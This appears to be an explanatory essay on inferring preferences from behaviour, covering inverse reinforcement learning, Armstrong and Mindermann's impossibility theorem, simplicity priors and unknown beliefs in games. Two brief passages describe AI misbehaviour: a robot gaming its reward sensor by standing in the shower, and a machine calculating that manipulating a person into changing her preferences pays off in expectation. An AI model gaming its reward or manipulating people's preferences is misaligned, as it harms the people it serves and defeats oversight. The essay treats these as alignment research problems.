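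Suppose Vera is on the ramp and another car is approaching on the motorway. She can go or wait. If she goes and the other driver makes room, the rest of her trip is worth 10 to her. If he doesn't, she has to brake hard and it is worth 0. If she waits, it is worth 5. Neither going nor waiting has any reward of its own. Discounting by 0.9, she compares

$$\text{go: } 0.9 \times 10 \times B = 9B \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$$

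Drivers make room 80 per cent of the time, but Vera thinks they do so only 40 per cent of the time. She therefore expects going to be worth 0.9 less than waiting, so she goes 29 per cent of the time.

Suppose an observer knows the values 10, 0 and 5 and assumes that Vera knows the true odds. The observer calculates that going should be worth 7.2 to her, which is 2.7 more than waiting. To explain why she usually waits, the observer has to give going a reward of −3.6, which makes her seem to dislike merging.

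The size of the error follows from a formula. Let $V(s')$ be the value to her of being in state $s'$, and $B^*$ the true probabilities of the other driver's actions. Then this reward function explains her policy perfectly under the true probabilities:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_b \left[B(b|s) - B^*(b|s)\right] \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

The second term is her mistake about the other driver, converted into units of reward. For going, it is $0.9 \times (0.4-0.8) \times 10$, or −3.6. For waiting, it is zero, because the value of waiting doesn't depend on what the other driver does. Shaped versions of $\hat r$ also fit, so the observer faces both ambiguities. Choosing the right member of the shaping family would not remove the mistake.

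If a road sign told Vera the true odds and she believed it, she would go 94 per cent of the time. The observer would predict no change, having assumed that she already knew the odds. The inferred reward would also be a poor goal for a machine. A self-driving car that knew the true odds and maximised $\hat r$ would value going at 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 and waiting at 4.5, so it would wait on the ramp even though Vera would have wanted it to go.

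Some newer methods learn directly from recorded sequences of states and actions, so they don't specify transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that these methods still assume the agent's beliefs match what really happened. In the study of serial fiction, for example, readers decide whether to continue by guessing how good the next episode will be, and the method assumes those guesses are right on average.

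Magnac and Thesmar call perfect expectations "quite a strong assumption though not surprising". They point out that an agent may be unable to learn the true odds from her own experience, because she never sees the results of actions she doesn't take. A driver who always waited on the ramp would never find out how often others would have made room. In their model, an agent can learn from watching other people if the hidden reasons for their choices don't persist from one period to the next.

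### Professional tennis servers

In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, Rust and Kin-Ping Wong reversed the inference by assuming that they knew the reward and using it to recover beliefs. A server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The states are the possible scores within the game, and the actions are the directions she can serve in. Her choices then reveal how she thinks each direction affects her chance of winning. Part of that is a belief about her opponent, since a serve is less likely to win the point if the receiver expects it.

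Knowing the reward isn't enough. With two states and two actions, five unknowns remain, four for the transitions and one for the discount factor, but the policy supplies only two numbers. Rawat and Rust explain that the researchers who studied servers also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. Those researchers concluded that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

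The assumption about the reward is much safer here than it would be for Vera, because the rules of tennis define winning. It could still be slightly wrong. If a player sometimes chose an easier serve to save energy for the rest of the match, the same method would attribute that choice to a false belief about where to serve.

### Learning from several agents at once

A learner who watches every agent in a game can at least see the behavior each agent was trying to predict. If the agents' beliefs are correct, the learner can infer them from the other agents' policies. But the learner must also infer more rewards, because with two players each player's reward may depend on both actions. That gives $SA^2$ rewards per player. With two states and two actions, each player has 8 unknown rewards and still only 2 observed numbers, even if the learner knows the transitions, the discount factor and the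 player's beliefs.

The extra freedom can make it impossible to tell friends from rivals. Suppose two commuters independently choose between a bridge and a tunnel, each taking either route half the time and correctly expecting the other to do the same. If the routes are otherwise equally good, neither has a reason to change. Both may want to travel together, both may want to avoid each other, or one may want to meet the other, who wants to get away. Till Freihaut and Giorgia Ramponi's *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes equilibrium, and its feasible reward set contains all these possibilities. More observations wouldn't rule any of them out.

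In 2011, Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Drew Bagnell proposed inverse equilibrium, a method that predicts play without identifying a single reward function. It assumes that play is close to a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players' actions may be linked, for example by a traffic signal they can all see, but no player could gain by following a rule such as "whenever I would have taken the bridge, take the tunnel instead". The predicted play is at least as rational as the observed play under every reward function the learner considers possible, and is otherwise as random as it can be. The method can therefore make predictions without determining whether the commuters are friends, but it still relies on a form of equilibrium.

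According to Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, researchers who infer preferences from games without assuming equilibrium have mostly studied people who play the same game many times. For example, Denis Nekipelov and colleagues estimated bidders' values in auctions by assuming only that bidders learn from experience well enough to do about as well in the long run as they would have with the best fixed bid.

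Chui and colleagues studied people who saw each game only once, when there is the least reason to expect correct beliefs. Each player had three actions, and participants saw the payoffs of every outcome. The researchers then treated each payoff as if it came from some units of a good plus or minus some money:

$$u = vx + p$$

where $x$ is the number of units, $p$ the money and $v$ the value of a unit. They knew $v$ but hid it from their models, and checked how closely each model could recover it from the participants' choices. Participants never saw the split into goods and money, so trouble with the arithmetic couldn't affect the results.

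Nash equilibrium did worst at recovering $v$ and at predicting choices. Quantal response equilibrium, which allows noisy choices but still assumes that players' beliefs are correct, could also give inaccurate values. The best model combined several levels of reasoning, with noisy choices at each level, and described in detail how level-0 players, who don't think about their opponents, behave.

Most of the improvement came from how level-0 players were modelled, and less from how the more sophisticated players reasoned about others. The usual level-k models assume that level-0 players choose at random, in which case their choices would contain no information about what they want. Chui and colleagues assumed instead that these players follow a mixture of simple rules, such as favouring the action with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest outcome or the largest total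 for both players. Even a player who ignores her opponent then reveals something about her preferences.

These results suggest that a learner can sometimes do without the assumption of equilibrium, but the task was much easier than recovering a whole reward function. The models had to estimate only one number, which was the same for every player, and they were given the formula relating it to each payoff.

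## Can preferences be recovered when the agent's rationality is unknown?

An observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is can't tell from behaviour alone what the agent wants. Watching Vera on two roads was enough to identify her reward function only because the observer knew the formula by which she turned rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a formula, every possible reward function fits the behaviour.

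Paul Christiano described the difficulty informally in the 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought that even the "easy" problem of using this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants was wide open. A machine that has to do better than the person must decide which entries in the table are mistakes, so Christiano called the model of those mistakes "the main affair". Accuracy can't be used to choose that model, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her mistakes too. Christiano accepted that a simple model of mistakes can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but he doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

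### Planners and compatible pairs

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), an early version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, makes the problem precise. Formally, a planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person's planner includes her biases, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. The observer knows her policy $\pi_h$ exactly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

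$$p(R) = \pi_h$$

Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible. Their first theorem states that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. For any $R$, the planner $p$ that ignores its input and always returns $\pi_h$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi_h$, so $p$ and $R$ are compatible. This proof, which they call trivial, works because the observer has placed no restriction on the planner.

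More data wouldn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which a second environment can sometimes resolve.

### Five explanations for taking the stairs

Ruth works on the fourth floor and always takes the stairs, although the lift works. A sensible explanation is that she finds climbing unpleasant but wants to be fit. Suppose climbing has a reward of −0.2 and makes her fit the next day, and being fit has a reward of 0.5. A planner that looks one day ahead gets a total reward of 0.3 from the stairs and 0 from the lift, so it takes the stairs.

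Each row of the table is a compatible pair:

| Planner | Reward function | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: looks a day ahead and picks the better action | −0.2 for climbing, 0.5 for each day she is fit | To be fit without having to climb |
| Negated: looks a day ahead and picks the worse action | 0.2 for climbing, −0.5 for each day she is fit | To climb without getting fit |
| Indifferent: takes the stairs whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing |
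| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the stairs, 0 for the lift | To do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the stairs, 0 for the lift | To do anything else |

The second row is the double negation of the first. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Negating both parts of a pair then leaves the policy unchanged:

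$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi_h$$

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the planner contains all the information about Ruth's behaviour. In the other two, the reward function contains all of it, and the planner would be the same for anybody.

All five pairs predict that Ruth will take the stairs tomorrow, but they imply different ways for a machine to help her. A pill that kept her fit without climbing would be a good gift if the first row is correct and a terrible one if the second is. There are other sensible pairs too. For example, Ruth may just want to get to her desk quickly and wrongly believe that the lift is slow, in which case the most helpful thing would be to tell her how fast it is.

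### How costly a wrong guess can be

Suppose a machine has to assign Ruth an office in a new building. She can reach one office only by stairs and the other only by lift, and for all the machine knows, the reward for either could be anything from −1 to 1. If $V_R(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ is expected to bring under the reward function $R$, then the machine's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy:

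$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)$$

If the machine chooses the stairs and Ruth's rewards are −1 for the stairs and 1 for the lift, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it chooses the lift and the rewards are reversed, its regret is also 2. Tossing a coin is safer because its expected reward is 0 in both cases, so its regret is 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the machine can't improve on this. For any policy it adopts, some compatible reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret:

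$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The proof starts with the reward function that has the largest gap, $D$, between its best and worst policies. If the machine's policy is in the lower half of that gap, it falls short of the best policy by at least $D/2$. If it is in the upper half, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, and the machine's policy is then at least $D/2$ below it. The observer can't rule out either reward function, because both are compatible with what the person does.

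The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that bad outcomes are likely. A machine with good reason to think that Ruth doesn't systematically work against herself could expect to do much better than the bound, but it can't get that reason from her behaviour. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's reviewers objected that the paper contained no human data, and that existing methods perform well enough in practice even though they don't guarantee the true reward function. This is a fair point about machines that imitate an expert at a task the expert does well, but it is less reassuring for a machine that has to outdo the expert or work in a new setting.

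Another reviewer pointed out that the bound wasn't new. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for machines that may receive false reward signals. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the lower one it gets for baking cakes. The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse and a corruption that undoes the reversal, so that both produce the same readings. An unknown planner obscures the link between rewards and behaviour in much the same way. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the theorem and thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

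### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Researchers can usually draw conclusions despite theorems of this kind by preferring simpler explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, any number could follow 2, 4, 6 and 8, but most people expect 10 because the rule that gives 10 is simpler than the alternatives. One might hope that Occam's razor would also favour the sensible account of Ruth over the absurd ones.

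Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives objects with shorter programs a higher probability before any data are observed, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

The degenerate pairs are simple because a programmer can build them from any other compatible pair with a few short operations:

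- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 for anything else
- attach the zero reward function to a planner, or the greedy planner to a reward function
- put a minus sign in front of both parts of a pair

A "reasonable" programming language, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, is one that can express these operations briefly. Suppose each adds at most $c$ bits, and let $(p,R)$ be any compatible pair, including the simplest one there is. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, and two more operations give the indifferent planner $p_{ind}$ with its zero reward function:

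$$K(\pi_h) \le K(p,R) + c$$

$$K(p_{ind}, 0) \le K(\pi_h) + 2c \le K(p,R) + 3c$$

The greedy pair takes the same number of operations, and the anti-greedy pair takes one more. If $c$ were 20 bits and the simplest explanation of a human took a million bits, each of the three pairs would need at most 1,000,080 bits.

The double negation is even closer to the original. It takes one operation to produce, and the same operation turns it back, so

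$$|K(p,R) - K(-p,-R)| \le c$$

A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit in its description could still favour one of the two pairs by a large factor, but which one depends on arbitrary features of the description language, such as whether "pick the largest" is shorter than "pick the smallest". Economists describe agents as maximising utility and engineers often describe controllers as minimising cost, and neither description is simpler. The choice becomes dangerous only when someone tells another machine to maximise the function in the chosen pair.

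One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for the sensible account of human beings, and a simplicity prior based on that language would favor that account. But the designer would already need to have the account. The result holds for every language that can express the operations briefly, which should include any language in ordinary use. The reviewer who had seen the bound before also objected that Armstrong and Mindermann set no upper limit on the constant, and a huge constant would make the inequalities worthless. This is a real gap in the algebra, though it seems unlikely that inserting a minus sign would take thousands of bits.

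Other measures of complexity don't make the idea work either. A prior that also penalises running time might count against the greedy pair, because its planner has to check every available action to find the one with a reward of 1. But the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would still allow a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

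Machine-learning researchers use many other ways of favouring simple models, known as regularisation. Rohin Shah, who republished one of Armstrong's posts on the subject, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to all of these methods. He still takes the proof as a sign that they wouldn't be enough to recover preferences.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether Occam's razor should guide decisions at all. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to use criteria such as simplicity to choose one hypothesis from those that fit the evidence equally well, though he admitted the choice would be somewhat arbitrary. The paper notes that he never explained why they should choose only one. A machine could instead consider many reward functions and avoid actions that would be terrible under any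 of them. But if it puts no restriction on the planner, the regret theorem limits how much this caution can achieve.

### Are sensible explanations more complex?

The inequalities show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they don't show that sensible pairs are more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that sensible pairs are more complex, but their published paper states this only as a conjecture.

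Their argument uses a function that measures how far each action falls short of the one with the highest immediate reward:

$$B(s) = R(s,\pi_h(s)) - \max_a R(s,a)$$

$B$ is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair. In the sensible account of Ruth it is −0.2, because climbing is always the less pleasant choice at the time. For a real person with a sensible reward function, $B$ would vary between situations in a complicated way, reflecting her long-term plans as well as her mistakes.

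A program that outputs the sensible pair needs only a few more lines to output both the policy and $B$. So if $B$ contains a lot of information that no short program can extract from the policy, the sensible pair must be much more complex than the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be simpler than the sensible pair, because they are hardly more complex than the policy.

The 2017 version proves this step, but only by assuming that $B$ remains complex even when the policy is known. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

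The assumption could still be false. Perhaps people work by pursuing goals with a particular set of biases, and the shortest program for their behaviour has to include both. In that case $B$ would be easy to compute from that program, and the sensible pair could be as simple as any other. Nobody has found a short rule for extracting people's biases from their behaviour, but this is only weak evidence for the assumption, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs.

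If sensible pairs are among the simplest, an observer with a simplicity prior has only a few close rivals to exclude, chiefly the double negation. Assuming that people generally act for their own goals and not against them might exclude most of these rivals. If the conjecture is true, however, there may be a vast number of simpler pairs that are wrong in less obvious ways, and excluding the absurd ones would only lead the observer to the next simplest.

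### Explanations that predict equally well

Scientists often treat two theories that make the same predictions as equally good. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but this doesn't matter in practice because both give the same answers.

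Which reward function a machine infers matters because the machine may go on to maximise it. A reader's comment on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. An AI might infer that she would rather not need coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. Or it might infer that she wants heroin, since she would probably seek it out after trying it once, and that she is making a mistake by not trying it. Either account predicts everything she does if it is paired with a suitable planner.

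Physicists sometimes face a similar problem. They need to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions to work out what would have happened from a different starting point. A "law" that just listed every event in history would give them the wrong answers. They can often set up new starting conditions in an experiment and see what happens, but nobody can give Ruth a different reward function, leave her planner alone and watch what she does. An experimenter could pay her to take the lift, but would have to assume that she wants the money.

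### When someone can change the agent

Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not be enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its will. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it may always do what it wants, and the switch changes what it wants.

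A machine that isn't sure which of these is right may have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a woman will collect 10 units of reward over the next hundred days if the machine leaves her alone. The machine could instead manipulate her into pressing a button all day. Under her original reward function, that would be worth 8. If manipulation really changed what she wanted, it would be worth 100. A machine that gives this second possibility a 5 per cent chance expects manipulation to bring

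$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6$$

which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine maximising expected reward may therefore act on an unlikely reward function because it is so easy to satisfy.

### Normative assumptions

To get any further, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which lets the observer distinguish between two pairs that produce the same policy. Such pairs also produce the same observations, so observing the person's behaviour can neither supply the assumption nor test it. The easiest way to express one is as a prior that makes some pairs more probable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is without an additional premise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the result as a constraint, concluding that methods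 that use behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

People make such assumptions about one another all the time. A colleague who sees Ruth walk past the lift may decide she wants the exercise, and other colleagues would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can agree on judgments like these only because they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

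Asking Ruth wouldn't avoid the need for assumptions. If she says she takes the stairs to keep fit, her answer is also behaviour, and the greedy pair explains it with a reward for saying those words. A listener who believes her is assuming that people usually tell the truth about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a good model of when people are truthful in moral discussions would be an especially valuable assumption, because it would let a machine learn from everything people have said about right and wrong.

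Readers of Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. One pointed out that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is reason enough to reject the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want. Another proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is good at achieving it. This rule could fail badly if people were unknowingly heading for a terrible outcome, because the machine would conclude that they wanted it. Armstrong agreed that obvious assumptions exclude many reward functions, including all the degenerate ones. But he thought that many of the remaining ones would be simpler than the right one, and that someone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand.

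Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says the theorem does not imply that human preferences are unknowable. In his optimistic scenario, a machine needs only a few labelled examples, such as a case of a known bias and the statement that people are at least weakly rational, to learn roughly the right concepts of preference, belief and bias. It can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, and learn the rest from them.

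In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the three categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to be influenced by a number they have just seen, is formally very close to a taste. Someone who will pay more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number may be making a mistake, or she may enjoy wine more after seeing high numbers, as she might enjoy it more with cheese. If many biases are like this, the machine's categories will be wrong once it moves beyond its labelled examples. It won't be able to correct them by reading psychology papers, because it will treat the papers as more behaviour to predict. Armstrong adds that a more intelligent machine would have the same trouble, just as even an ideal learner would misclassify images if its training examples had the wrong labels.

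## How are the two impossibility results related?

An agent's planner includes her beliefs, so an observer who doesn't know what she expects of others lacks part of the planner, while the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's result knows none of it.

### Beliefs as planners

Let $x$ be a player's action and $y$ the other player's, and let $B(y)$ be the probability she gives to $y$. If she maximises expected utility, her planner is

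$$p_B(u) = \arg\max_x \sum_y B(y)\,u(x,y)$$

with some fixed rule for ties. Each belief gives one such planner. An observer who knows that she is rational, but not what she believes, knows that her planner is one of these. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem it could be any function from reward functions to policies.

The second class is far larger. Suppose an observer has narrowed Dina's utility function down to ten candidates, and she has no taste shocks, so she goes in whenever $a + bB$ is above zero. A planner assigns one of two actions to each candidate, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible planners. But $a + bB$ is a straight line in $B$, so as her belief rises from 0 to 1, her choice under each candidate changes at most once. These changes divide the beliefs into at most eleven ranges, each of which gives one planner, so unknown beliefs account for at most 11 of the 1,024.

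Assuming equilibrium leaves only one planner, the one whose belief matches what Omar actually does. *DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring a game's rules from how agents learn to play it, points out that even then, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Because best-response planners are a subset of all planners, two explanations that an observer can't tell apart when only beliefs are unknown are also indistinguishable when the whole planner is unknown. The reverse doesn't hold, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't show that the problem of unknown beliefs is insoluble.

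The two problems also look alike in terms of probability. Armstrong and Mindermann write the chance of seeing a policy, given a reward function, as

$$P(\pi\,|\,R) = \sum_p P(\pi\,|\,R,p)\,P(p)$$

and note that it is undefined without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. For a rational player, a prior over beliefs does the same job. Suppose Dina goes in one Friday. If she wants company ($a=-2$, $b=4$), she does this when $B$ is above 0.5, and if she wants the office to herself ($a=2$, $b=-4$), when it is below 0.5. An observer who thinks all values of $B$ equally likely gives her going in a probability of one half in both cases, and learns nothing from it. One who is sure that $B$ is 0.6 concludes that she wants company.

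### Who has made the connection

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, come closest to treating both problems together. The parameters of their planners can include a utility function, mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and a tendency to seek or avoid utility. They accept that inferring anything useful from behaviour requires restricting the planner or its parameters, but they think that assuming perfect optimality is too restrictive. Their investigator fixes some parameters and infers the rest. They write about a single agent in an uncertain environment, so another player would have to be part of that environment, as the other drivers were for Vera.

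False beliefs and flawed planning can also explain the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in to temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on whether people fall short of the best policy because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are irrational. In the notation above, the question is whether someone's planner is outside the class of best responses, or inside it with a bad $B$.

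Other writers link the two fields more loosely. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls revealed preference theory similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem alongside Samuelson's idea. None of these works compares the theorem with the results on unknown beliefs in games. The comparison below is derived from the definitions on both sides, except where a source is cited.

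### Which utility functions a choice rules out

A choice rules out no utility function if the planner is unrestricted, but if the player is rational, it rules out exactly those that make the chosen action dominated. The rational case is Pearce's theorem, which *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) uses to translate between dominance and beliefs.

Seeing several choices made under one belief rules out more. Suppose an observer wonders whether Dina has these utilities:

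| | Omar goes in | Omar stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dina goes in for the full day | 3 | 0 |
| Dina goes in for half the day | 2 | 2 |
| Dina stays at home | 0 | 3 |

None of her actions is dominated, so any one of them could be her best response. But if she goes in for the full day one Friday and stays home the next, with the same belief and no taste shocks, these can't be her utilities, because half a day gives her 2 and tossing a coin between the other two actions would give her only 1.5 on average, whatever Omar did. In general, several actions can all be best under one belief only if every mixture of them is undominated. An unrestricted planner could still produce both choices from these utilities, or from any others.

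### Reversing the utility function

Assuming that a player is rational doesn't always let an observer tell her utility function from its negative. Suppose she chooses $x$ over $x'$, and neither action dominates the other. Let

$$D(y) = u(x,y) - u(x',y)$$

be her gain from $x$ if the other player does $y$. Since $x'$ doesn't dominate $x$, there is some $y_1$ with $D(y_1) \ge 0$. Since $x$ doesn't dominate $x'$, there is some $y_2$ with $D(y_2) \le 0$.

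If her utility function is $u$ and she is certain of $y_1$, then $x$ is a best response. If her utility function is $-u$ and she is certain of $y_2$, her gain from $x$ is $-D(y_2)$, which is at least 0, so $x$ is again a best response. Both utility functions therefore fit her choice.

Whatever her belief $B$, certain or not, $x$ is a best response under at least one of $u$ and $-u$, because her expected gain from $x$ is $\sum_y B(y)D(y)$ under $u$ and the negative of that under $-u$.

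Armstrong and Mindermann's double negation keeps the player's belief fixed but uses the planner $-p_B$, which picks the action with the lowest expected utility. No belief can make a rational player behave this way in general. When the outcome doesn't depend on anyone else, she picks the better action whatever she believes about others, while $-p_B$ picks the worse one.

With three actions, the rational version can fail. Given the utilities in the table, half a day is Dina's best response if she thinks Omar is as likely to go in as not. If all the utilities were negated, half a day would give her −2 and the coin toss −1.5, so she would never choose half a day. An observer who sees her go in for half a day and knows she is rational can therefore rule out the negated utilities. Without assuming rationality, the observer can't rule them out, because an agent that minimises its reward would choose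 half a day under them.

Where the reversal works, a machine that knows Dina is rational may do no better than one that knows nothing about her planner. Suppose it has seen her go into the office once. Staying at home is worth 0 to her, and being in the office is worth either 1 with Omar and −1 without him, or the reverse. Both possibilities fit her choice. The machine must decide whether to invite Omar on a day when she will be in. Either decision could leave her 2 worse off than the other, the largest possible loss when utilities run from −1 to 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, which is half the maximum, the same fraction that Armstrong and Mindermann found for arbitrary planners.

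### What more data adds

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their result from two milder ambiguities that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described. The first comes from changing the scale of the reward function and is harmless. An observer can remove the second by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. Unknown beliefs in a game create an ambiguity closer to this second kind. Varying Omar's bonus leaves two constants undetermined, but the observer can determine them by watching Dina when she knows what Omar will do.

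Suppose she goes in on 12 per cent of Fridays when he is on leave, 88 per cent when he has to be in, and 60 per cent when he can choose. Here are three explanations, with logit shocks:

| | Omar is on leave | Omar has to be in | Omar can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants company, favours the better action, and thinks he goes in 60% of the time | 12% | 88% | 60% |
| She wants the office to herself, favours the better action, and thinks he goes in 40% of the time | 88% | 12% | 60% |
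| She wants the office to herself, favours the worse action, and thinks he goes in 60% of the time | 12% | 88% | 60% |

All three explanations fit the last column. The second relies on a different belief about Omar, so it fails when she knows what he will do. An observer who assumes that she favours the better action can work out everything else. The first column gives $a = -2$, the second gives $a + b = 2$, and the third then gives $B = 0.6$. This requires her payoffs and the distribution of her shocks to be the same in all three situations.

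The third explanation fits every column, and even an observer who knows her whole policy, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, can't rule it out. Data from one situation help with another only if the planner uses the utility function in the same way in both, which best-response planners do but an unrestricted planner doesn't have to.

### What an observer can check

Dina's beliefs are about something the observer can see. If she is right about Omar, the observer can learn what she believes from Omar's attendance. If she is wrong, the ratio test can reveal the error, but not what she believes instead. The observer has nothing comparable to check a planner against. To judge how well Dina pursues her goals, he would have to compare what she does with what would be best for her, which requires the reward function he is trying to find.

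The ratio test doesn't check the planner either. If Dina favoured the worse action, the quantity that Aguirregabiria and Xie calculate from her choice probability under bonus $t$ would be

$$S_t = -(a + bB_t)$$

and the minus sign would cancel when the observer divided one difference by another. She would pass the test as long as her beliefs were correct.

Aguirregabiria and Xie exclude such players by assuming that people choose the option with more expected utility and that utility rises with money. An agent who preferred less money and always acted against her own preferences would behave exactly like a normal one. The assumption that rules her out is therefore normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although hardly any economist would think it needed defending.

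Choices can reveal even mistaken beliefs once an analyst has settled on a class of planners. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much attention to pay to their options before choosing. In its simplest version, without hidden differences in taste, an analyst can identify one part of people's utility and the cost of attention without knowing their prior beliefs. If those beliefs are unknown, the analyst can identify only certain features of the other part. But if the analyst can identify both parts of utility and the cost of attention, they can also infer the beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

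Three parameters in Jarrett and colleagues' model describe how closely an agent's actions follow their value, how optimistic the agent is and how it reacts to surprises. Each can be positive or negative, and reversing the signs of all three and of the utility function leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. So even in a model with a few interpretable parameters, the analyst has to decide which of the two sets of signs describes the agent.

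### Random choices and fixed policies

The analogy is imperfect because the two results describe behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's human takes one action in each state, and the observer knows which. Dina's observer knows only the frequencies of her choices, which he attributes to taste shocks.

This matters little for the planner theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up can also represent policies that look random. The proof would also still work if planners returned choice probabilities instead of actions, because a planner that ignores its input can return any probabilities.

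Taste shocks matter more for the result about games. They sometimes lead a player to take an action that is worse on average whatever the others do, so a single choice no longer rules out any preferences. How often the player chooses each action still rules some out, as Dina's 60 per cent did, if the observer knows the distribution of the shocks.

If an economist doesn't know the distribution of the players' payoff shocks, the choice frequencies from a single game rule out nothing, as Haile and colleagues showed. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* proves a similar result by calculating the expected payoffs that the frequencies imply, then giving each player a shock distribution that produces exactly those frequencies. Armstrong and Mindermann do much the same when they choose a planner that always returns the observed policy. So an economist who assumes that players are rational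 and have correct beliefs, but assumes nothing about their shocks, can learn hardly more about their preferences from one game than an observer who knows nothing about their planners.

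## Can a learner find out people's biases and beliefs from data?

A learner can infer people's biases and false beliefs from data, but every method of doing so avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by ruling out some planners in advance. Some methods rule out enough planners to reach a single answer, or at least a most probable one, while others assume less and leave a range of possible answers.

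### Choosing from a list of biases

One approach is to list the biases a person might have and infer from the data which ones she has. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers someone's tastes together with her false beliefs and her weakness for temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by $d$ is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k$ is 1 and delays are in days, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. She will therefore plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 on day 30.

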